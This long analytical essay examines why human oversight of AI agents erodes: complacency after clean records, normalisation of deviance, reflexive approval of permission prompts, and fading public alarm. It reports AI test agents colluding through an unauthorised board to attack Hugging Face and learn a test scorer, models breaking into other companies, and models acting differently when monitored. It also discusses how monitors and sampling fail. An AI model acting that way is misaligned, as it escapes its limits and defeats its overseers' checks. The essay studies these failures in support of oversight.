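Psychologists who study automation define complacency more narrowly. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring it, most definitions have three parts: a person monitors an automated system, checks it less often than some proper standard, and performs worse as a result. This works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the standard and causes the failures, but less well for AI agents. There is no agreed standard for how often to check them, and a careless overseer who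 has been lucky so far wouldn't count as complacent.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has had no failures in n trials, and each trial has the same independent chance f of failure. The chance of such a record is (1 − f)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

After a large number n of deployments without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean deployments are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. At a million deployments a day, that would be 3,000 failures a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence level takes about 3 million clean deployments.

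The true rate may be much lower than this upper limit, or even zero. Someone who started out thinking every rate equally likely would estimate about 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 clean trials. But a cautious decider also has to consider the upper limit, and how much evidence is enough depends on how large the loss from a failure would be. Under the rule, oversight stops being worthwhile when p falls below c/(e × L), so a decider who uses the upper limit needs about 3 × e × L/c clean trials. With the earlier invented figures (e at 0.5, L at 1,000 and c at 5), that is 300 trials, and if the loss were 1,000 times larger, it would be 300,000. A clean record can therefore justify relaxing about small dangers fairly quickly, but hardly ever about the largest ones.

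Even 3 million clean trials would be weak evidence about a different system. A model too weak to get past a firewall has a perfect record of staying behind it, but that record is no reason to trust a more capable successor to stay there. A similar problem arises when the same model is given more authority. A thousand weeks of drafting emails without incident are good evidence about how it handles that task, but not about how it would run a company's bank account, where mistakes also do more harm.

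In a simulation by Overman and Bayati, an agent learned its route over 5,000 practice runs in a grid without lava. They then put lava across the paths in three places, and the route ran straight through all three. A perfect record in the first grid could not have shown that the route would be dangerous once lava was added.

A test record can also mislead if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 findings that models sometimes behave differently when monitored and that, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

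Finally, people count the failures they don't notice as successes. If they notice only one failure in ten, 1,000 apparently clean deployments are still consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

### Why people watch reliable systems less

Operators of automated systems were becoming complacent long before AI agents existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias, a related problem, persists despite training and instructions, and it affects teams as well as individuals. A second reviewer may therefore add less protection than a manager expects.

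Reliability makes complacency more likely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people who operate systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 5,000 years to work that many, so almost no operator ever sees such a failure.

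Tiredness also makes people worse at spotting rare events, even when they have no reason to trust the system. A break can help a tired overseer, but it does less for one who still expects nothing to go wrong.

A more reliable system can be safer even if its overseer becomes complacent. Suppose a system makes 10 serious errors per 1,000 tasks and an alert overseer catches 80% of them, so 2 get through. An improved system makes 1 error per 1,000 tasks, but its bored overseer catches only 10%, so an average of 0.9 get through. The improved system is safer if its remaining errors are no worse than the old ones, but more dangerous if each does three times as much harm.

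### How NASA got used to damaged seals

An organisation can become complacent even when its staff pay close attention. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a process she called the normalisation of deviance. People get a result that violates their own expectations, find a reason to accept it, and then treat it as normal, so that only a worse result counts as a warning.

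The accident developed over more than four years:

1. The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. The designers expected that hot gas would never damage the rings.
2. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a ring. They investigated, and flights continued.
3. In 1984 they found erosion on several more flights. They calculated that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal the joint, and managers accepted limited erosion as a known risk.
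4. In January 1985 a shuttle took off after unusually cold weather, with the joints at about 53°F (12°C). Gas blew past the first ring in a joint, but the second ring held.
5. On a flight that April, gas burned through a first ring and damaged the second. NASA placed a formal restriction on launches because of the joint, then waived it for each flight that followed.
6. On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected a much colder night than before any earlier launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. NASA managers disputed their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled them.
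7. Challenger took off the next morning. A joint leaked, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven people on board.

Twenty-four shuttle flights had returned safely before the Challenger accident. By the 3/n rule, that record was consistent with a loss rate as high as about 12% per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that engineers put the risk at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Supporting that lowest figure from flight experience alone would have taken about 300,000 safe flights. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions in total and lost two shuttles, a rate of about 1 in 68.

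Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown without a disaster, but its record contained many warnings that managers ignored by counting only safe returns. They also overlooked part of the record when they considered temperature. All four earlier launches with joints below 65°F had shown O-ring damage, compared with only three of about twenty warmer ones. The discussion before the launch concentrated on the flights with damage, and because some of those had taken off in warm weather, cold didn't seem to matter much.

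Vaughan concluded that the managers, under pressure to keep flying, had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. In her account, each decision made sense to them given the one before. So an organisation can lose its will to act on a danger without anyone becoming lazy or dishonest. Normally the people who wanted to launch had to show that it was safe, but by the last evening the engineers in effect had to prove that it was unsafe.

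Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The shuttle had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and engineers accepted many oddities that never hurt anyone. If NASA had stopped for every oddity, the shuttle would never have flown. Normalisation was incomplete, since the Thiokol engineers objected to the launch, but they lacked the authority to stop it.

An AI developer could repeat this pattern. Suppose a model edits its own logs during a test but does no damage. The safety team investigates, finds a plausible cause and approves the release. The next model does it slightly more often, and the team reports that its behaviour is in line with the previous model's. Each comparison is accurate, but the team originally expected that no model would edit its logs. Comparing each new model with that expectation, as well as with its predecessor, would make the drift much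 easier to see.

### When prevention hides the danger

A very good safeguard can prevent even the small failures that would warn people of a danger. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computer programs that stored years as two digits and might fail when 1999 became 2000. Little went wrong, which could have been because of the repairs, but many people decided that the danger had been a hoax. Sceptics had a better argument when they pointed to countries that spent much less and also had few problems, although those countries benefited from other people's repairs to shared software.

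The 3/n rule shows how far this problem can go. If oversight prevents a share e of failures, a system that would fail at rate f on its own fails at rate f × (1 − e) under oversight. After n clean trials under oversight, the upper limit on the rate without it is therefore

3 / (n × (1 − e))

For 1,000 clean deployments, the limits are as follows.

| Share of failures that oversight prevents | Highest plausible failure rate with oversight | Highest plausible failure rate without it |
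|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 30% |

A manager can't tell from a clean record alone whether a safeguard is excellent or useless. The record is a fairly good reason to remove a useless safeguard, but if the safeguard is excellent, the record is almost no evidence about what would happen after its removal.

Counting what the safeguard stops is more useful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a feature of its programming agent in which an automated check replaces the user in approving or blocking each action. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses Claude Code, the check blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Some of those actions may have been harmless, so someone would have to read a sample before concluding that the check prevented damage.

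### People who supervise AI

Practice helps overseers who have lost the skill to recognise a bad action. It may do little for those who have lost vigilance, because they could still recognise a bad action but aren't looking for one.

Mitchell and colleagues argued in August 2026 that working with AI agents damages both. Their position paper reports no new experiments, so its argument depends on the studies it cites. Many of those concern older forms of automation or people's own reports of feeling detached from their work. The studies of programmers mostly suggest that they become less vigilant. For example, experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests, shortcuts that save time and usually work.

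The paper also describes how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, training could teach systems to write confident, oversimplified summaries, which would make the next round of oversight worse. This is plausible, but the paper presents it as a risk rather than an observed effect.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. Many users have adapted by turning off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched them off altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for a broad class of commands.

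When the prompts do appear, users approve 97% of them. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many people click by reflex. But the approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts, because if 99% of commands were safe, a careful user would approve 99% of them. Users do reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they haven't stopped thinking altogether, although they may dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

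Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study, and partway through each session one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline in detection suggests lost vigilance, since testers wouldn't forget in one afternoon what a dangerous command looks like. But each tester saw only one such command, so the figures come from different people at each stage, and those who got through many prompts quickly may have been less careful from the start. Testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, which a gradual loss of vigilance can't explain. Some may have lacked the skill to recognise the danger or not cared much about a test environment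 that wasn't theirs. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace these prompts with its automated check.

The study of clinicians cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to a demonstration of lost skill. Before clinics in Poland introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. A few months after its introduction, the figure for examinations done without AI was 22.4%. The doctors can't have missed growths by trusting AI too much during these examinations, because they weren't using it. They may still have lost the habit of searching carefully, which is partly a matter of vigilance, and the patients or workload may also have changed.

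A simple experiment could distinguish lost vigilance from lost skill in overseers. Researchers could show them recorded cases and warn them that one contains a serious problem. Overseers who had only lost vigilance should then find it about as often as they used to, while those who had lost skill would keep missing it.

### The Oversight Game

An agent and its overseer might also learn to use oversight only when it is needed. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, an agent chooses whether to act on its own or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can step in only when the agent asks.

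Their main result is that, under certain conditions, if the agent benefits from switching from asking to playing at some point, the human can't be worse off. The proof splits each side's value (the total reward it expects) into two parts:

- agent's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the human's strategy
- human's value = Φ + a part that depends only on the agent's strategy

The agent's value and the human's value both contain the same quantity, Φ. When the agent changes its own strategy, the second part of its value stays the same, so it can gain only if Φ rises. That rise also benefits the human, but the second part of the human's value might fall, so the proof has to assume that it doesn't.

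The first assumption, that both values split in this way, makes the game a potential game. A designer can satisfy this assumption by giving both sides the same reward. If each side's reward can differ from the shared one by up to κ per step, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.99, as in the grid agent's training, this limit is 400κ, so even small differences can make the guarantee very weak.

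The other assumption, "ask-burden", is that being asked does not in itself benefit the human. This seems reasonable for someone approving routine payments, but doubtful for a doctor who stays in practice by answering the agent's questions, a benefit the model leaves out.

The safe solution with the least oversight, mentioned earlier, is stable, but complacency on both sides can be too. The table shows the shared reward at a step where the agent's proposed action is certain to be unsafe. It uses the penalties from the lava simulation: 50 for a violation and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

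| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome by far is for the agent to ask and the human to oversee. But when the human always trusts and the agent never asks, either one who changes course alone loses 0.1 and gains nothing, so neither can escape the bad outcome alone. In the simulation, the agent began by asking about half the time and the human by overseeing about half the time, so they often discovered that doing both together worked. A human who has spent a year approving everything starts from a much worse position.

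The players also learned from failure, since at first they broke the safety rule in about 15% of runs and received the large penalty for each violation. In the test with software tools, the trained agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the language model playing the human oversaw in 99.8% and 2.7% of them, respectively. Real overseers rarely get such practice with failure. If oversight works, they may go years without seeing a failure, and their estimate of the danger can fall until overseeing no longer seems worth even a small effort.

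### The case for checking less

It is often rational to relax checks as evidence of reliability accumulates. A manager who reads every email from an employee of ten years is wasting time she could spend supervising a new employee. If a clean record could never justify fewer checks, people would have to watch a calculator as closely as an experimental AI agent.

Constant checking also uses up the attention it depends on. In *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, Sharpe (2025) argues that perfect sustained attention is theoretically impossible for humans. People who are required to approve every action may therefore approve many without checking them carefully.

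Anthropic's figures support this argument. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have blocked just under 90%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users had chosen their own settings, so other differences between them could explain part of that gap. Still, if these results hold up elsewhere, people who approve every command themselves are less safe than people who let the automated check do it.

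This is a good argument for replacing constant human checks, but not for removing checks merely because nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic tested the replacement against known dangers before relying on it, much as the first manager did with her forged invoices. Mitchell and colleagues also want fewer interruptions. They recommend letting agents act freely within set limits, having machines check whatever doesn't require judgment, and saving people's attention for decisions that do.

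Checking a random sample can also save a lot of attention when the danger is repeated misbehaviour. If a person carefully reviews 5% of an agent's actions, they have about a 95% chance of catching an agent that misbehaves 60 times (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), but only a 5% chance of catching one that needs to misbehave only once. So sampling suits small, frequent errors, but every irreversible action still needs a check. Anthropic likewise recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

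Replacing people with an automated check also shifts the vigilance problem to whoever has to notice if the check stops working, and that person will be watching an even more reliable system. One remedy is to create failures on purpose. Airport security software projects images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see weapons far more often than passengers carry them. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output in the same way. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, her employer can roughly estimate e without waiting for an accident. The researchers warn that employers could misuse this kind of monitoring to judge staff. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who learns to recognise the fakes may score well and still miss genuine errors.

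## Whether incidents and public alarm restore the will to control

If a clean record makes people complacent, a bad enough accident should make them more careful. The will to control AI may therefore rise when people see evidence of danger and fall when they stop seeing it, as drivers slow down after passing a crash and speed up again a few miles later. This is a rival to the view that the will to control AI simply wears away.

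If the will to control AI only erodes, companies and governments will keep loosening control even as evidence of danger builds up. If it responds to evidence, they will tighten control after a serious incident and make real sacrifices to do so. The second half of 2026 is a fairly good test, because the public learned within a few months that AI agents from several companies had broken into other organisations' computers.

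### The attack on Hugging Face and what came out afterwards

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes how some agents, usually ones with impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat and came across one another. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they began working together through an unauthorised message board. By 11 July roughly 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their task.

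Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and about a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and said on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a break-in by its Muse model in August. In September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

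Google's case happened two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but the public heard about it two months after the attack. So some of the apparent surge in incidents came from increased disclosure. This complicates the view that incidents restore the will to control AI, because how much evidence of danger people find depends partly on how hard they look. A company that has lost interest in control will look less hard and find less evidence that could renew its interest.

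The record of even the best-documented incident has gaps. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though it says such agents are often unreliable. A later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside its remit. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report, published the same day, did not disclose everything. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last.

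### Protest groups

PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, wants to halt the development of more powerful models. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack. They reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

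The resignation brought in nearly seven times as many volunteers in a week as the attack had. One insider's prediction is weaker evidence of danger than an attack by 700 agents, but it is much easier to understand, and it came on top of weeks of bad news. If the will to control AI does grow in response to danger, it seems to depend on whether the danger makes a clear and frightening story.

Growth in street protests has been less dramatic. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimates that about 300 people joined a London march in February 2026, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports "hundreds" at a march in November, after all the disclosures. The clearest growth came before the attack. Volunteers may still matter more than marchers if they stay and learn to lobby, but the groups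 have little money to keep them busy. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls the groups very underfunded and thinks there is little time left to slow AI down. Gates, who used to run such a group, is sympathetic to them but also knows their budgets.

### Polls before and after

Americans were worried about AI long before July 2026. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters, reported in Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys with random samples. In one of them, the Pew Research Center found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew published this result in September but conducted the interviews in late June, before the attack.

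Polls after the attack also found a great deal of worry:

- In September, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- In Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control.
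- In an October poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI and 73% a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, as The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports.

None of these polls repeated a question from just before the attack, so they can't show how much it changed people's minds. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* comes closest. Between 2023 and 2026, the share concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Conservatives could read about the same break-ins as liberals, but perhaps they took their cue from President Trump, who had called such fears a hoax. Evidence of danger may not raise the will to control AI unless people hear about it from someone they trust.

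People who worry about AI may still be unwilling to make the sacrifices that control requires. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it, partly because most thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) describes a September poll for Politico in which 45% to 51% of people in each of six Western countries favoured a pause in building more powerful systems, while 31% to 40% wanted to carry on. But nearly half of Trump's voters also said that the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

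The November midterms tested how much this worry mattered to politicians. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept of the two biggest networks of pro-industry political committees. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. The industry had apparently noticed that its support could hurt a candidate. However, voters still didn't rank AI high among the issues that decided their vote, and much of the anger concerned data centres and electricity bills. People who vote against a data centre to keep their bills down weaken the industry's influence, but they may have no opinion on whether AI systems should have off-switches.

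### Courts and governments

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, dropping a safeguard will look more expensive to every developer. But companies also risk lawsuits for showing restraint. In September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press.

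The European Union was best placed to act because it had already passed a law. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the companies' tests. If they are right, Europe has the will to control AI but only part of the capacity, because the Act does not apply to the kind of testing in which the July attack happened.

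Britain and the United States have so far produced more promises than legal duties. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of incidents, but indicated that a British AI bill should wait until countries had agreed on principles. In the United States, Trump set up a task force, and several companies signed a commitment to police themselves. Members of both parties in the House of Representatives also proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would require leading developers to include outside evaluators in their development process. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that OpenAI supports the act. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing won't change what companies do unless someone also requires them to fix the problems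 testers find.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and China said in its account of the talks that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

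So governments moved in the direction the rival view predicts. But by early December, the strongest powers any of them could use came from a law Europe had passed well before the attack.

### What the companies gave up

The companies could act faster. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that, during a security sprint, OpenAI also paused 25% of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems. On 28 September, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns.

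Sam Altman had announced the new attitude two weeks earlier. In Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he says that pacing AI does not mean stopping it, and that companies needn't wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before they act. He also says OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before major runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). This is more relevant than another check before release, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

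On 30 November Dario Amodei and Altman both published essays. Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help research its successors.

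Altman's essay, written with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more ambitious and less specific. "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", he wrote in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The essay proposes requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would set these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and will publish its own figures. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) notes the essay's argument that shared standards would stop careful companies from losing out to careless ones.

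The six-week delay is significant if, as Amodei argued, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would use up half of its lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay gives up as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

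Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the decision. If that is literally true, the delay is poor evidence that incidents restore the will to control AI. But he had already called for a slowdown in September, after two months of disclosures, and his rivals had started to agree with him. The incidents may have mattered mostly by making caution respectable, since a chief executive who proposed a delay in 2025 would have had to justify it to investors with almost no support from peers.

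Some staff doubt that these steps are enough. Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others thought training should stop. This is a journalist's account, with no count of how many employees hold each view. But the employees it describes have access to the models, and in this case familiarity seems to have made them more worried. Axios also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some dangers, but agents inside a company can still attack other organisations, as OpenAI's did in July.

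### The charge of self-interest

Critics have long suspected that AI companies talk about danger for profit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic wanted rules that would suit it and burden its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks instead that Clark and Amodei mean what they say. He quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's staff are sincere but calls the company hypocritical because its own work makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build AI.

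Shapira's criticism is harder to answer than Sacks's. A marketing plan doesn't easily explain why employees doubt their own models, and a company that only wanted to burden its rivals wouldn't need to delay itself. But a company that is sincere about safety may still give it up when it gets expensive.

The companies also have financial reasons both for and against caution. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay (the Financial Times reported an 8% rise), so investors didn't treat caution as a loss. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit and had good reason to sound responsible. HR NEWS reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to the network of committees that opposes strict AI regulation. He then co-wrote an essay asking for shared limits on the whole industry. He may have changed his mind, or he may want limits without a regulator to enforce them, and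 his next donations will be better evidence of which is true than the essay is.

A safeguard adopted out of self-interest can still work, but it is less reliable. A company that secures its models to please investors, for example, may stop doing so once investors lose interest.

### Whether the alarm will last

In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to most domestic problems goes through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages:

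1. The problem exists and worries experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which believes that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and that some of them benefit from the problem.
4. Interest gradually declines.
5. Attention moves elsewhere, but agencies and programmes created in the second stage often survive and go on having effects.

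Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people didn't suffer from it directly, if its causes benefited many people, and if it wasn't exciting for long. AI meets at least the first two conditions. The July attack harmed almost nobody outside two companies, and millions of people like using chatbots. Break-ins by rogue AI agents are exciting, but they will become less so as they recur. On this account, the United States was somewhere between the second and third stages at the end of 2026, because people were worried enough to want a slowdown and already aware that China might not join in.

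The rule p × e × L > c shows why the third stage is so damaging. With the earlier invented figures, e is 0.5 and L is 1,000, so a safeguard that costs 5 seems worthwhile while p is above 1%, and one that costs 12 while p is above 2.4%. Suppose people normally put p at 0.8%, an incident adds 4 percentage points, and this extra alarm halves every six months. After t months their estimate is

p = 0.8% + 4% × 0.5^(t/6)

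It falls below 2.4% after about 8 months and below 1% after about 26. The same incident therefore sustains support for the cheap safeguard more than three times as long as for the expensive one. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law would act after support for both had lapsed. New incidents would renew the alarm, but the better the safeguards work, the fewer incidents there will be.

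Some safety rules have stayed in force long after the alarm that produced them had faded. The Titanic had lifeboat places for only about half of those on board, and more than 1,500 people died when it sank in 1912. A treaty of 1914 required lifeboat places for everyone and set up a patrol to watch for icebergs. The First World War interrupted the treaty, but countries agreed on a new version in 1929. The patrol and the basic requirement for lifeboats were still in place more than a century after the sinking. Lifeboats are cheap compared with a ship, an inspector can count them, and competing shipping lines have to carry them too.

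Rules about offshore drilling have been less stable. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused the largest marine oil spill in US history. The government split up the agency that had both promoted drilling and policed it, and in 2016 the new safety agency issued stricter rules for controlling wells. In 2019, under a president who wanted more drilling, the same agency relaxed some provisions but kept most of them. In 2023, under another president, it tightened some provisions again. The safety agency survived, as Downs would have expected, but its will to control the industry changed with the president.

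Protest might slow the decline. *Go Mobilize*, a 2023 essay, compares the first protests against catastrophic AI risk with earlier campaigns against genetically modified crops, and concludes that the AI protesters' main handicap was a lack of political allies. They have more potential allies now. But most of the companies' new measures look more like the drilling rules than like lifeboats. A delay, for example, is expensive, each company imposes it on itself, and outsiders can't easily check what it achieved.

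### What would count as a lasting change in 2027

If companies kept their existing promises once they became inconvenient, that would be much better evidence that the will to control AI has recovered than a further promise would. So would proper investigations of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

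| What to watch | Sign of a lasting change | Sign of fading alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's next model | Training starts after Anthropic shows what it improved, or the company extends the delay | Training starts in January with no account of what improved |
| The 14-day wait | Anthropic keeps it after a rival takes the lead | Anthropic shortens it or adds exceptions |
| Staff moved to safety work | Most are still there at the end of the year | Most have gone back to building products |
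| OpenAI's perplexity figures | OpenAI publishes them even when they help its rivals | OpenAI stops or publishes selectively |
| The next serious incident | Outside investigators get the access METR asks for | The company investigates itself |
| Law | A regulator can block an unsafe model, and inspects internal tests | Companies still police themselves |

Even good results would be hard to interpret if AI agents kept breaking into companies all year, because each break-in would renew the alarm. A better test would be six months or more without a publicised incident, while at least one competitor gained ground. If Anthropic kept its waiting period through those months and Congress still passed a law with some force, the will to control AI would no longer depend on recent incidents.

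## How the pressures combine, and what AI systems add to them

An incident can renew the will to control AI, but the pressures that weaken it usually come together. A manager deciding whether to keep a safeguard may need to cut her budget after two years without an incident, while a colleague tells her that rivals will build the same thing anyway. Each of these pressures alone might sway her only a little.

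### Four small changes

The usual invented figures for the rule p × e × L > c are 2% for p, 0.5 for e, 1,000 for L and 5 for c. Complacency might lower p to 1.6%, the belief that nobody can hold AI back might lower e to 0.45, and some sympathy for AI successors might lower L to 900. Competition, users' attachment and concern for the AI system might together raise c to 6.5.

| What changes | Benefit | Cost | Oversight |
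|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | kept |
| Only p | 8 | 5 | kept |
| Only e | 9 | 5 | kept |
| Only L | 9 | 5 | kept |
| Only c | 10 | 6.5 | kept |
| p, e and L | 6.48 | 5 | kept |
| All four | 6.48 | 6.5 | dropped |

The first three changes multiply to leave 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 of the original benefit, while the fourth raises the cost by 30%. With these figures it takes all four to end oversight, so everyone who contributed can truthfully say that their own part was harmless on its own. Reversing any one of the four would also be enough to keep oversight in place.

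These figures were chosen to land just past the threshold. If p had started at 20%, the same four changes would leave a benefit of 64.8, and oversight would clearly still be worth keeping. Small pressures can combine to reverse the decision to keep oversight only when that decision was fairly close to begin with.

### Less monitoring, fewer warnings

The will to control AI and the capacity to do so can also weaken each other. Suppose a company reads every transcript that its AI agents produce and finds 20 worrying ones a year, from which its managers estimate that p is 2%. It then cuts the monitoring budget and reads only 80% of the transcripts. It finds 16, and managers who look only at the count lower their estimate to 1.6%, even though the agents are as dangerous as before.

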